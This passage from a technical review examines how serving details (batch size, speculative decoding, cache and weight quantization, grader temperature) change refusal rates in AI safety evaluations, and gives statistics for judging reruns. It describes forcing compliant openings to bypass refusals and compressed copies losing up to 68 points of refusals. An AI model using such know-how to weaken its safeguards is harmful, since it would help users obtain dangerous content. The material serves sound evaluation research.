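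The post's argument about sample size holds without the count. Sending more requests won't reliably average out differences between providers, because a router doesn't assign providers at random. It may send a baseline test to one company on Monday and, after that company's service goes down, send the main experiment to another on Tuesday. The difference between the companies would then look like an effect of the experiment. Logs connected with the R1 rerun show something similar. Under the same configuration, one run of the model QwQ split requests between Nebius and DeepInfra 90 to 10, and another split them 15 to 85.

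Paying more doesn't reliably help either. The author found that the most expensive endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B served it in 8 bits, while a cheaper one served the original 16-bit version. Several people in the discussion recommended renting a GPU and installing the engine on it. This gives an evaluator nearly as much control as owning the machine, but is less convenient for someone who keeps stopping to adjust the prompts.

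### Tool requests that fail before the model runs

Tests of agents also depend on settings that control how tools are described to the model and how the engine recognises an attempted tool call. Tang and Zheng found that Ollama rejected tool requests for some models before running them. They also measured how often other small models produced a valid tool call, using eight episodes of a coding task for each model.

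They tried three ways of presenting the tools. In the first, the request listed them only in a special field, which the engine converts into text for the model. In the second, the prompt also described the tools and the required format in plain words. In the third, the prompt contained the description and the special field was empty.

| Model | Special field only | Field and description | Description only |
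|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0% | 35% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 23% | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 82% | 44% |

For the Qwen models, the description accounted for most of the difference. Llama 3.2 also needed the special field, because it was trained to make tool calls in its own format and the text-only method doesn't use that ability. No single way of presenting the tools suits every model, so an evaluator comparing the harmful actions of two agents could make either agent look safer by choosing a presentation that agent handles badly.

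With only eight episodes, these percentages are very uncertain, and they also depend on how the evaluator calculates the average. In the description-only test, the smallest Qwen model failed within a turn or two in seven episodes. In the other, it got stuck in a loop and made valid calls for 41 turns. Averaging over episodes gives the 34% in the table, but counting all the turns together gives 85%. Both calculations use the same model output, so the difference doesn't come from settings or rounding. Two groups could disagree by 51 points because one report gave a "valid call rate" without specifying how it was averaged.

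Forcing the model to produce valid calls doesn't solve the problem. An engine can restrict the model to tokens that fit the required format. Under that restriction, all nine local models produced a valid call in every single-step trial. But a model that has to call a tool on every turn can't stop. Tang and Zheng cut one of them off at 869 turns in a single episode.

When an agent records no tool calls, Tang and Zheng recommend checking first whether the engine rejected the request or returned nothing, and then whether it has the right software for recognising that model's calls. An evaluator should conclude that the model didn't try only after ruling out both problems. Developers may be tempted to skip these checks in a safety test because they hope to see zero harmful actions.

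### What a rerun report must state

The table combines Pape and colleagues' recommendations for each kind of access with details that the other comparisons showed to matter.

| Kind of access | What the report must state | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Own or rented hardware | Engine and version; exact weight file and precision; type and number of chips, with drivers; chat template, system prompt and start tokens; every decoding setting; batch size, prompt caching and other optimizations | Effects of rounding, unless both sides use matching deterministic setups |
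| A single provider | Provider; exact model identifier; dates of the run; every setting in the request; limits on output and context; any revision mark or fingerprint in the response | Engine, precision, batch size and unannounced changes |
| A router | All the details for a single provider; the router and the version of its interface; routing policy; the provider and model behind each answer; whether retries and fallbacks were on | The same, and whether the router passed on every setting |

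Evaluators need to state a setting's value even if they left it at the default. A usable description of a refusal test on an evaluator's own machine might be: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 16 bits, vLLM 0.10.2 on one H100, the model's own template with one start token and no system prompt, temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.0, at most 256 tokens per answer, one request at a time, prompt caching off. This fits in three lines of an appendix, and a hash of the weight file would make it more exact.

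Artificial Analysis publishes this kind of description for its reference deployments. For gpt-oss-120b, it lists eight NVIDIA B200 chips, SGLang 0.5.13.post1, CUDA 13.0, the precision of different parts of the model and the main options used to start the engine. An outsider who gets a different result can at least start from the same setup.

Whatever kind of access they have, evaluators should publish the result for each prompt as well as the average. Without those results, an outsider can't tell whether hundreds of answers changed between two runs with matching scores, or whether changes mostly run in one direction. Evaluators should also keep the raw answers and count rejected requests, empty responses and timeouts separately from refusals.

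Reports on hosted models need dates because the service can change while its name stays the same. Li and colleagues include the time of measurement in their definition of a hosted model, along with the provider, model version, context limit and other properties. Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important evaluations of hosted models and describing the results as time-dependent.

Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that is meant to change whenever the software behind the model does. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models (2025)* recommends recording it along with the random seed, but warns that fingerprints change frequently and that a fixed seed doesn't make a run fully reproducible. An evaluator should therefore save the fingerprint with every answer. If it changes halfway through a refusal test, the evaluator can compare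 the answers from before and after the change, or rerun the first half.

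## Whether refusals shift more than other answers

Most comparisons that separate the effects of settings from those of arithmetic used mathematics and quiz questions. A company that checks only scores on such questions after a software update assumes that refusals are no more sensitive to the update than those answers are.

Refusals could plausibly shift more than other answers because they may depend more on the first few words. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites research that located refusal mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually refuses after opening with "I can't" and complies after opening with "Sure, here is". If the two openings are almost equally likely, changing one token can reverse the answer's label. In a long piece of mathematical reasoning, a different word near the beginning often leaves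 the final number unchanged.

Rounding differences can switch a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, and a blunt request for a bomb recipe rarely produces such a tie. A refusal test made up of such requests might therefore be very stable. Refusals also aren't unusual in depending on a single token, since multiple-choice questions depend on the letter of the answer.

An experiment by Kaya shows how much the distance from the boundary matters. Qwen2.5 3B complied with 1.6% of 562 harmful requests when it answered freely, and with 18.0% when Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and made the model continue. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share rose from 6.4% to 30.6%.

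Kaya then stored each model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16, which barely affected how well it predicted ordinary text. With the forced openings, about 10% of each model's labels differed between the 16-bit and 8-bit runs. But the overall rate of harmful answers moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, because the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out. Labels near the boundary therefore change easily, so in practice it matters how many of a test's prompts lie there.

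### Processing more requests at once

The most direct comparison of refusals with other answers comes from Kadadekar's paper on batch size, which combines four studies. In the first, Kadadekar ran three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero and varied the number of requests the engine processed together. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions designed to reveal social bias. The capability prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

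Among 31,410 scored answers, 0.51% of the safety labels flipped, compared with 0.14% of the capability labels. Kadadekar checked 63 flips by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were grading errors, such as failures to recognise a reworded refusal, so the flip rates don't show that refusals are nearly four times as likely to change.

The correction lowers the safety rate to about 0.16%, almost the same as the uncorrected capability rate. Quiz answers are easier to grade, so the same review would probably have removed fewer of their flips, but grading errors caused most of the original gap. Only one person did the review, so 0.16% is a rough figure. At that rate, changing the batch size would alter a label in about one in seven runs of a 100-prompt test.

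The second study extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so refusals no longer appeared more fragile than other answers. More answers changed in the safer direction, from compliance to refusal (159), than from refusal to compliance (81).

The share of safety labels that flipped ranged from zero to 2.39% across the 15 models. The type of safety training a model had received did not predict its flip rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. The flip rate was closely correlated (0.91) with how often the model's wording changed with batch size, which an evaluator can measure without a grader by comparing the text of the answers. The flip rates came from automatic pattern matching, so if this study had as many false flips as the first, the true rates are considerably lower.

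In the third study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and changed the other requests in the batch. The study found no overall effect, though it could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips that had a clear direction, 28 were towards compliance. That imbalance is hard to attribute to chance, but it rests on very few flips, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. Cankaya found that the contents of neighbouring requests never changed a model's arithmetic, which also makes a large effect unlikely.

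In the last study, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had appeared to flip in the first, using vLLM on an H100. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped. With vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, neither the labels nor the wording of the answers changed. Those kernels are designed to produce this result, so the study mainly confirms that rounding had caused the flips and that nothing else was varying. All 22 flips were on safety prompts, but the 55 candidates came from a search that had already found more flips among safety prompts.

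### Drafting tokens with a smaller model

Kadadekar also tested two common ways of making a model cheaper to run. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Under greedy decoding, the engine keeps a drafted token only if it is also the large model's most likely token. The answer should therefore be the same as without drafting, apart from rounding differences.

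In *Measurement-Validity Substrate and the Inference-Flag Safety Null Line*, Kadadekar reports that about 91% of answers were byte-for-byte identical under the strict form of this rule. Across 18 comparisons on AdvBench requests, refusal rates differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The tests included a 70-billion-parameter model and a draft model chosen to be adversarial. They cover only temperature zero, and Kadadekar advises repeating them before using speculative decoding at higher temperatures.

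*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) reports figures that fit Kadadekar's result less well. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5 7B refused 18 of 19 plainly harmful requests in the main experiment but only 12 of 19 in the experiment with speculative decoding. The experiments may have differed in some other way, such as the grader or the length of the answers, so this is weak evidence against Kadadekar. Running the 19 prompts with speculative decoding on and off, and everything else fixed, would show whether it caused the difference.

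### Storing the attention cache in fewer bits

The other technique, which many engines support, saves memory by storing the attention cache in 8 bits instead of 16. The cache holds intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token so far, so that the engine doesn't have to compute them again as the model writes. In a long conversation it takes up most of the memory.

Kadadekar compared answers with and without an 8-bit cache in vLLM, using models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters and several batch sizes and temperatures. On harmful prompts, no labels changed in 8,976 matched pairs. The only changes came from XSTest, a test set that includes harmless questions resembling dangerous ones. Most of these changes involved Qwen 2.5 models, whose refusal rate rose by less than one percentage point.

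It is surprising that none of the pairs differed. An 8-bit cache should disturb a model's arithmetic much more than a change of batch size does, and even at the batch-size rate of 0.16%, about 14 pairs would have differed. The most likely explanation is that the harmful prompts were far from the boundary between refusing and answering for these models. Kadadekar concedes that effectively only two of the four standard test sets in an earlier comparison could have revealed a difference. The result is good evidence that an 8-bit cache doesn't cause small models to answer blunt harmful requests, but it doesn't show what happens with prompts that a model only just refuses.

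Xu and colleagues got a different result with a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, which they served in vLLM and sent 100 AdvBench requests. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of them. With e4m3, the 8-bit format Kadadekar also used, it complied with 7 of those 99. With e5m2, an 8-bit format that has a wider range but less precision, it complied with 30 of them.

The two groups used different versions of vLLM and models of different sizes, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Qwen2.5 7B's unusual sensitivity to errors in the first layer's cache may also matter. When Xu and colleagues simulated a 4-bit cache, the model lost 90% of its refusals, but keeping the first two layers in 16 bits reduced the loss to 2%. Testing Qwen2.5 7B on Kadadekar's version of vLLM would show whether the model or the software is responsible.

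Even in this fragile model, refusals sometimes changed less than other answers. With a simulated 8-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals, but it failed 23% of the prompts it had previously passed on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Some of that was noise, since the 16-bit score differed by 5.5 points between two sessions, but a company that tested only refusals would have missed a substantial loss of quality.

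Xu and colleagues also tested ten other models with simulated caches. Their headline example is Mistral 7B, whose ability to predict text barely changed with a 4-bit cache. Their figures show that its refusal rate on AdvBench fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, with about 50 requests changing from refusal to compliance and about 44 changing in the opposite direction. They report a loss of 15.2% of refusals because their measure counts only the first kind of change, which makes ordinary instability look like a collapse of safety training.

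With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate fell from 99% to 10%, but a company would be unlikely to overlook this because the model also became almost useless at predicting ordinary text, and the grader counted it as refusing 97% of XSTest's harmless questions. A model in that state seems unlikely to give a criminal much help, although two human annotators who checked a sample of answers broadly agreed with the grader. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 72B refused about as often with a 4-bit cache as with a 16-bit one.

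### When only the wording of a refusal changes

An engine can also save memory by deleting part of the cache. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put about 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text before each of 200 harmful requests, then deleted 70% of the cache before Qwen2.5 3B answered. The model's refusal rate fell from 98% to 80.5%, as measured by a grader that looks for refusal phrases, while its score on a set of mathematics questions stayed at 50%.

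The model was still declining to help after the deletion, but in words that the phrase list didn't contain. So this isn't the pattern that a company should fear, in which refusals fall while the quiz score holds steady. A trained classifier put the refusal rate at 99% before the deletion and 99.5% after it. The two graders disagreed about 56 answers, and a human reader agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. For Llama 3.2 3B, the phrase-matching rate fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier's stayed at 100%.

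Deleting part of the cache may have had a small real effect in one test, where the classifier's refusal rate for Qwen2.5 3B fell from 97% to 92.5% on a different set of harmful prompts. Still, phrase matching is the same problem that inflated the flips in Kadadekar's first study. A quiz grader only checks for the right letter, but a phrase-matching refusal grader is also affected by style, which almost any change of stack alters. Safety labels can therefore look more fragile than quiz labels even when the model's decisions are equally stable.

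### Storing the weights in 4 bits

People who run models on laptops and phones usually use 4-bit copies of the weights, often made by someone other than the developer. Changing the weights has shifted refusals much more than changing the batch size has.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and weight format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of the compressed copies, measures of answer quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that run sample text through a model to decide how to round its weights. The worst case was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. After Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled a sample of the answers, all ten copies still met the criteria.

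Some of these losses may have a cause other than compression. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B also scored 8 points higher than the original on a measure of how closely answers match a reference. Compression seldom improves a model that much, so something else about the answers probably changed. It would be worth checking whether the original and the copy ran on the same engine with the same template, because this model's refusals also fell sharply in the Banterhearts tests when the serving program changed.

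Kaya, who works at a different institution, kept the template and engine fixed for the main comparisons and found smaller effects in both directions. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. A copy in another 4-bit format, MXFP4, complied 16 percentage points less often than the original. Both copies also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the lower compliance isn't clearly a safety improvement. Qwen2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction. When forced to begin with a compliant opening, its 4-bit copy continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, up from 18.0% for the original. A third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

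Kaya's reading of a sample of the answers suggests that the increase for Qwen2.5 3B was closer to 19 points than 6, though the margin of error runs from 6 to 33. The two figures differ mainly because many answers hit the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply, and the grading model tended not to count those as harmful.

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B in several 4-bit formats. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points, where a negative number means less refusal. The largest change among all six models is Kadadekar's result for Q4_K_M, a popular format in llama.cpp.

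| Format | Kadadekar, harmful requests | Kaya, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −22.7 | −1.0 |
| GPTQ | −20.9 | +5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | at most 2.7 in either direction | −2.5 |

They agree that Q4_K_M has little effect but disagree about the other two formats. They used different prompts. The copies also differed because Kaya made new ones with software for Apple computers.

Kaya's next experiment helps explain why two copies in the same format can behave so differently. Rounding changes every weight slightly, so Kaya tested whether any change of that size would shift a model's behaviour in the same direction, using copies with errors that were just as large but shuffled or random. Across six such copies of each model, behaviour changed by only about one point on average, although individual copies of Llama moved by as much as 7 points in either direction. Doubling the real rounding errors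 increased the original shift, and reversing their signs reversed the estimated shift, although neither reversed result was statistically significant by itself.

The direction of the change thus seems to depend on the specific errors in each copy, so it is unsurprising that audits disagree. Kaya cites an audit of 66 compressed copies that found no method was consistently the safest. An outsider trying to reproduce a refusal rate therefore needs the same weight file, not just one with the same number of bits.

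General quality checks won't reliably catch these shifts. One of Kaya's copies of Llama 3.2 3B had rounding errors half the normal size. Its ability to predict text was almost unchanged, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

### Which changes matter, and for which models

| Change of stack | Models tested | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 15 models, mostly 1 to 4 billion parameters | Up to 2.4% of safety labels flipped, with no consistent direction; about 0.16% after manual review of three models |
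| Speculative decoding at temperature zero | Several, up to 70 billion | At most 1.2 points |
| 8-bit weights | Several, 1 to 7 billion | Under 3 points |
| 8-bit cache | 1 to 4 billion | None on harmful prompts |
| 8-bit cache | Qwen2.5 7B | Down 6 points in one format and 30 in another |
| 4-bit cache (simulated) | Eleven models, 4 to 72 billion | Down 89 points for Qwen2.5 7B; under 4 points for the others |
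| 4-bit weights, Q4_K_M | Seven models, 1 to 7 billion | Under 3 points |
| 4-bit weights, other formats | 1 to 7 billion | From 68 points down to 16 points up |

These results don't support a general rule that refusals are more fragile than other answers. When only rounding changed, as with batch size, refusals and other answers flipped about equally often. Compressing the weights or the cache sometimes damaged refusals without lowering quality scores, and sometimes did the reverse, so a stable quality score is weak evidence that refusals are unchanged.

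Kadadekar produced the batch-size results, the speculative decoding results and much of the evidence on small models. Nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison between safety flips and capability flips. If another group repeated it on the same 15 models with a better grader, the results would show whether the two rates are still nearly equal. The evidence on larger models comes mainly from one simulation of the cache and one speculative decoding test, and none of these studies tested a closed frontier model.

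A company that compresses a model should compare refusals before and after on the same prompts. These should include some that the original model only just refuses, because a test of only blunt requests may miss a shift entirely. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which help show whether the model has started refusing more of everything. Kaya ran all the experiments on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory in about 108 hours, and checking a single compressed copy would take only a small fraction of that time.

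## When two runs count as agreeing

Almost any change to a serving stack flips a few labels, so two careful runs will rarely produce exactly the same refusal rate. Anyone comparing them needs a rule for how large a difference counts as a failed reproduction. Comparing the two rates isn't enough, because flips in opposite directions cancel out and a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

### The same score from different answers

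*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, all with results for individual questions. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, each model got 34 right that the other got wrong, so their results differed on about a third of the questions.

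Two runs in which the model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts could disagree on as many as 20 of them. If the model complies with ten requests for pirated software in one run and ten requests for nerve agents in the other, few people would say the runs agree.

Across all of Singh's comparisons, the typical share of results that changed was more than five times the typical change in score. An outsider therefore has to compare the runs prompt by prompt, after checking that the prompts match. Singh kept a question only if a hash of its full text matched in both runs, and found that some pairs of runs on a public leaderboard had no questions in common, which could not be detected from the leaderboard's scores.

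### A two-point gap on 500 prompts

Suppose a model refused 460 of 500 harmful prompts, or 92%, in a published evaluation. An outsider runs the same prompts on another stack and gets 450 refusals, or 90%. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | Flips in both directions | Flips only towards compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in the authors' run, complied in the outsider's | 25 | 10 |
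| Complied in the authors' run, refused in the outsider's | 15 | 0 |
| Same label in both runs | 460 | 490 |
| Difference in refusal rate | 2 points | 2 points |
| McNemar's test, *p* | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 90% interval for the difference, in points | −0.1 to 4.1 | 1.0 to 3.0 |

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the flips, the prompts whose label changed between the two runs. If the two stacks are equally likely to refuse, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction. To measure how uneven the split is, the test calculates (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

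For 25 flips against 15, the formula gives 100/40, or 2.5. An imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time (*p* = 0.11). For ten flips against none, the formula gives 10, and *p* is about 0.002. The exact coin-toss probabilities are 0.15 and 0.002. By the usual 5% convention, the outsider has found a real difference only in the run where all ten flips went towards compliance, even though it had a quarter as many flips.

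An outsider with only the two averages can't tell these situations apart. The standard test for two separate samples gives *p* of about 0.27 for both, because it treats the runs as if they used different prompts. Beyer and colleagues show how imprecise a single average is at the sample sizes common in safety research. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

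All of these calculations treat the prompts as a sample from a larger set of similar requests. Someone who cares only about these 500 prompts, and who has two exactly repeatable runs, doesn't need a statistical test. They only need to decide whether it matters that the second stack refused ten fewer prompts.

### Why "not different" isn't "the same"

With 25 flips against 15, the difference between the runs is not significant, but the outsider would be wrong to conclude from this that the result had reproduced. A large *p*-value can mean that the stacks behave alike or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Someone who ran only five prompts would almost never find a significant difference, and could claim to have reproduced nearly anything.

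To show that two runs agree, the outsider has to choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then show that the true difference is smaller. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference equally far below zero. In practice, the outsider can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between those two limits.

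For *n* prompts, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side. With 25 flips against 15, the standard error is 1.26 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to 4.1. If the margin is 3 points, the outsider hasn't shown that the runs agree, because the second stack's refusal rate could be the same or 4 points lower.

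With ten flips against none, the interval runs from 0.97 to 3.03, so this case narrowly fails too. The formula is only approximate with so few flips, so the 0.03 overshoot means little. The difference is probably real, but it may be too small to matter.

A difference can also be both real and within the margin. If the outsider had run 1,000 prompts and found 20 flips in one direction and none in the other, the interval would be 1.3 to 2.7 points. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, reports that McNemar's test found a difference between the two languages for four of the 12 models. But the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point margin, so *NOLLI* describes the scores as statistically distinguishable but practically equivalent.

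An equivalence test on refusal rates still doesn't measure agreement on individual prompts. If 20 of the 500 prompts had flipped each way, the difference in refusal rates would be zero, with a confidence interval of about 2 points on either side. The runs would pass at a 3-point margin despite disagreeing on 40 prompts. The outsider should therefore report the number of flips in each direction along with the test result.

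### How many prompts it takes

The number of prompts needed depends mostly on how often labels flip and on the equivalence margin. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the two stacks have the same true refusal rate.

| Share of prompts that flip | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 430 | 1,710 |
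| 5% | 480 | 1,070 | 4,280 |
| 8% | 760 | 1,710 | 6,850 |
| 12% | 1,140 | 2,570 | 10,280 |

Each entry is (1.645 + 1.282)² times the share that flips, divided by the square of the margin. Singh uses the same formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives numbers about 28% lower. But 0.842 allows for the outsider's estimate straying too far in only one direction, and it can stray too far in either. With Singh's numbers, the chance of passing is therefore about 60%, not the stated 80%.

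Even the larger prompt counts are too low if the two stacks truly differ. If 8% of prompts flip and the second stack's true refusal rate is 2 points lower, it takes about 4,900 prompts to show that the gap is under 3 points. Beyer and colleagues report that most jailbreak datasets have 100 to 500 prompts, so many reruns will be too small to show close agreement, whatever their results. If an outsider runs 100 prompts and no labels flip, up to about 3% of similar prompts could still flip on the new stack.

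The margin is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from statistics. A margin of three points may be reasonable for rude jokes but far too wide for help with biological weapons. The outsider has to set the margin before the run, since almost any two runs agree if it is wide enough.

Hardly anyone seems to state a numerical margin in advance when comparing compressed models with their originals. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had done so. Most of the 1,707 comparisons were also undecided, meaning they neither met the equivalence test nor showed a significant difference. Among 1,398 involving compressed copies made by volunteers, 5% met a 2-point equivalence test, 27% showed a significant difference, and 69% showed neither. (A few did both.) One company's more recent copies met the equivalence test more often, but 78% of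 those comparisons were undecided.

Kadadekar is an exception, having used a 3-point margin in one of the studies of the 8-bit attention cache. All 12 combinations of model and test set fell within that margin, but only two of the four test sets could really have revealed a difference.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Before attributing a difference in results to a change of stack, the outsider needs to know how much two runs on the same stack would differ. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

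Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the share of labels that flip between two runs, because a prompt counts as unstable if even one of its 20 labels differs from the rest. The runs also covered temperatures from 0 to 1, whereas someone reproducing an evaluation would normally use the original temperature.

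| Model | Prompts with mixed labels over five runs, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 | Over all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Larsen also reports how often a prompt's five answers shared the most common label. Together with the figures in the table, this suggests that any two runs would disagree on roughly 2% to 6% of prompts at temperature zero and roughly 6% to 12% at temperature 1. They would disagree less with only two labels. Across all 20 runs, the average share of unstable prompts fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

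By this standard, 40 flips among 500 prompts (8%) is more than we would expect from two greedy runs on one stack but ordinary for two runs at temperature 1. Ten flips (2%) is ordinary in either case. But ten flips in the same direction are still stronger evidence of a real change, because random variation should push labels both ways.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Requests about self-harm were the most stable, though Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found only 15 in that group. A test with many copyright requests will therefore have a higher baseline than one made up of blunt requests for weapons.

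Authors can make this comparison much easier by running their own test at least twice and publishing both sets of labels. If an outsider's run differs from the authors' first run no more than the authors' second run does, readers have little reason to attribute the difference to the hardware or serving software. The repeats should vary something, such as the batch size, or the seed at a temperature above zero. Pape and colleagues usually got identical scores from twelve greedy repeats on one engine, and if the baseline difference is zero, any engine that gives a different score will seem to disagree.

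For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature zero but only 90.3% at temperature 1. At higher temperatures, the outsider should therefore compare the share of refusals among several answers to each prompt instead of a single label.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that the results of repeated tests of one model at temperature 0.7 varied enough to affect a researcher's interpretation. The results varied more when they also repeated the training. Five copies of a small Llama model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. An outsider who retrains a model may therefore get a score nine points from the published one without having made a mistake.

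### Detecting that a model got worse

A company that has updated its serving software needs to know only whether the model got worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted McNemar's test for this in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using exact coin-toss probabilities and counting only deterioration as evidence. For the 25 flips towards compliance and 15 towards refusal, their version gives *p* of about 0.08. An outsider checking a published score should normally keep the two-sided test, since an unexpectedly high refusal rate would also contradict that score.

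The Amazon team tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B with about 25,000 quiz and instruction-following questions. Some of the changes, such as rerunning the same command or using an older chip, should not have affected quality. Others stored parts of the model's data in fewer bits.

| Change | Results that flipped | Change in accuracy, in points | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
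| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.8% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| 8-bit copy of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |

The last two rows show why the number of flips is a poor guide by itself. The 8-bit copy and the 8-bit cache flipped nearly the same share of results, but only the cache lowered accuracy. Neither a rule rejecting any change with more than 5% flips, which would have excluded both, nor a rule accepting any drop under 2 points, which would have allowed both, would have distinguished them.

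Detecting a drop of 0.79 points took thousands of questions. If 9% of labels flipped on a 500-prompt refusal test, a company could easily miss a drop in the refusal rate of less than about 2.2 points, because it would not be significant at the 5% level even with the one-sided test.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times at a low temperature on a large quiz and removed the questions whose result never changed. The quiz shrank by almost half but kept about 89% of the questions that flipped with the 8-bit cache. For refusals, this would mean dropping prompts that a model always refuses. The remaining prompts would help detect changes, but nobody should quote the refusal rate on them as the model's overall rate. A severe fault might also affect the dropped prompts, so the full test is still worth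 running occasionally.

Safety tests often combine several kinds of prompts, and a pooled comparison can hide changes that cancel out. In the Banterhearts tests, Llama 3.2 3B refused fewer jailbreaks but more AdvBench requests after a change of serving program. To catch such changes, Kübler and colleagues add two tests to the pooled one. The first is based on the worst drop in any single category, and the second combines the categories' separate *p*-values. They flag a model if any of the three tests is significant. This could in theory raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, though in their simulations it usually stayed well below that.

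A significant difference between two runs doesn't identify its cause. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. The team tried the same copy in another engine and found a much smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in vLLM rather than the compression.

### Graders that change their verdicts

If a language model does the grading, the label can change even when the answer doesn't. Some of the flips counted so far as changes in the model's behaviour may therefore come from the grader.

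*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, a testing program published by Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its grading model without setting a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. On borderline answers, the verdict changed between identical runs. In the worst case, 20 attempts split almost evenly between pass and fail.

Setting the grader's temperature to zero made its verdicts more consistent, but not completely. Tamba made 690 grading calls to models from two providers, under several settings. Of seven borderline answers, one or two still got inconsistent verdicts even when the grader could choose only the most probable token. Because these answers were borderline, the result doesn't show how often a typical verdict changes. Some newer Claude models don't accept a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as graders can't apply even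 this partial fix.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety graders changed their votes at temperature zero. It suggests that this may be reasonable, because a grader that switches between two answers may rate them about equally safe. A single vote loses that information, so the paper recommends repeating the grading and averaging.

Larsen could separate the grader's inconsistency from the model's in some cases. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical answers in all five runs for 154 prompts, but the grader still gave mixed labels for nine of them. The grader alone therefore caused at least nine of the model's 81 unstable prompts at that temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the grader was inconsistent on only one of 643 prompts with identical answers. The grader, Claude, was running at its default temperature, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

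To prevent flips of this kind, the evaluator should grade the text once when two runs produce identical answers to a prompt, and use that label for both.

### Graders that disagree with each other

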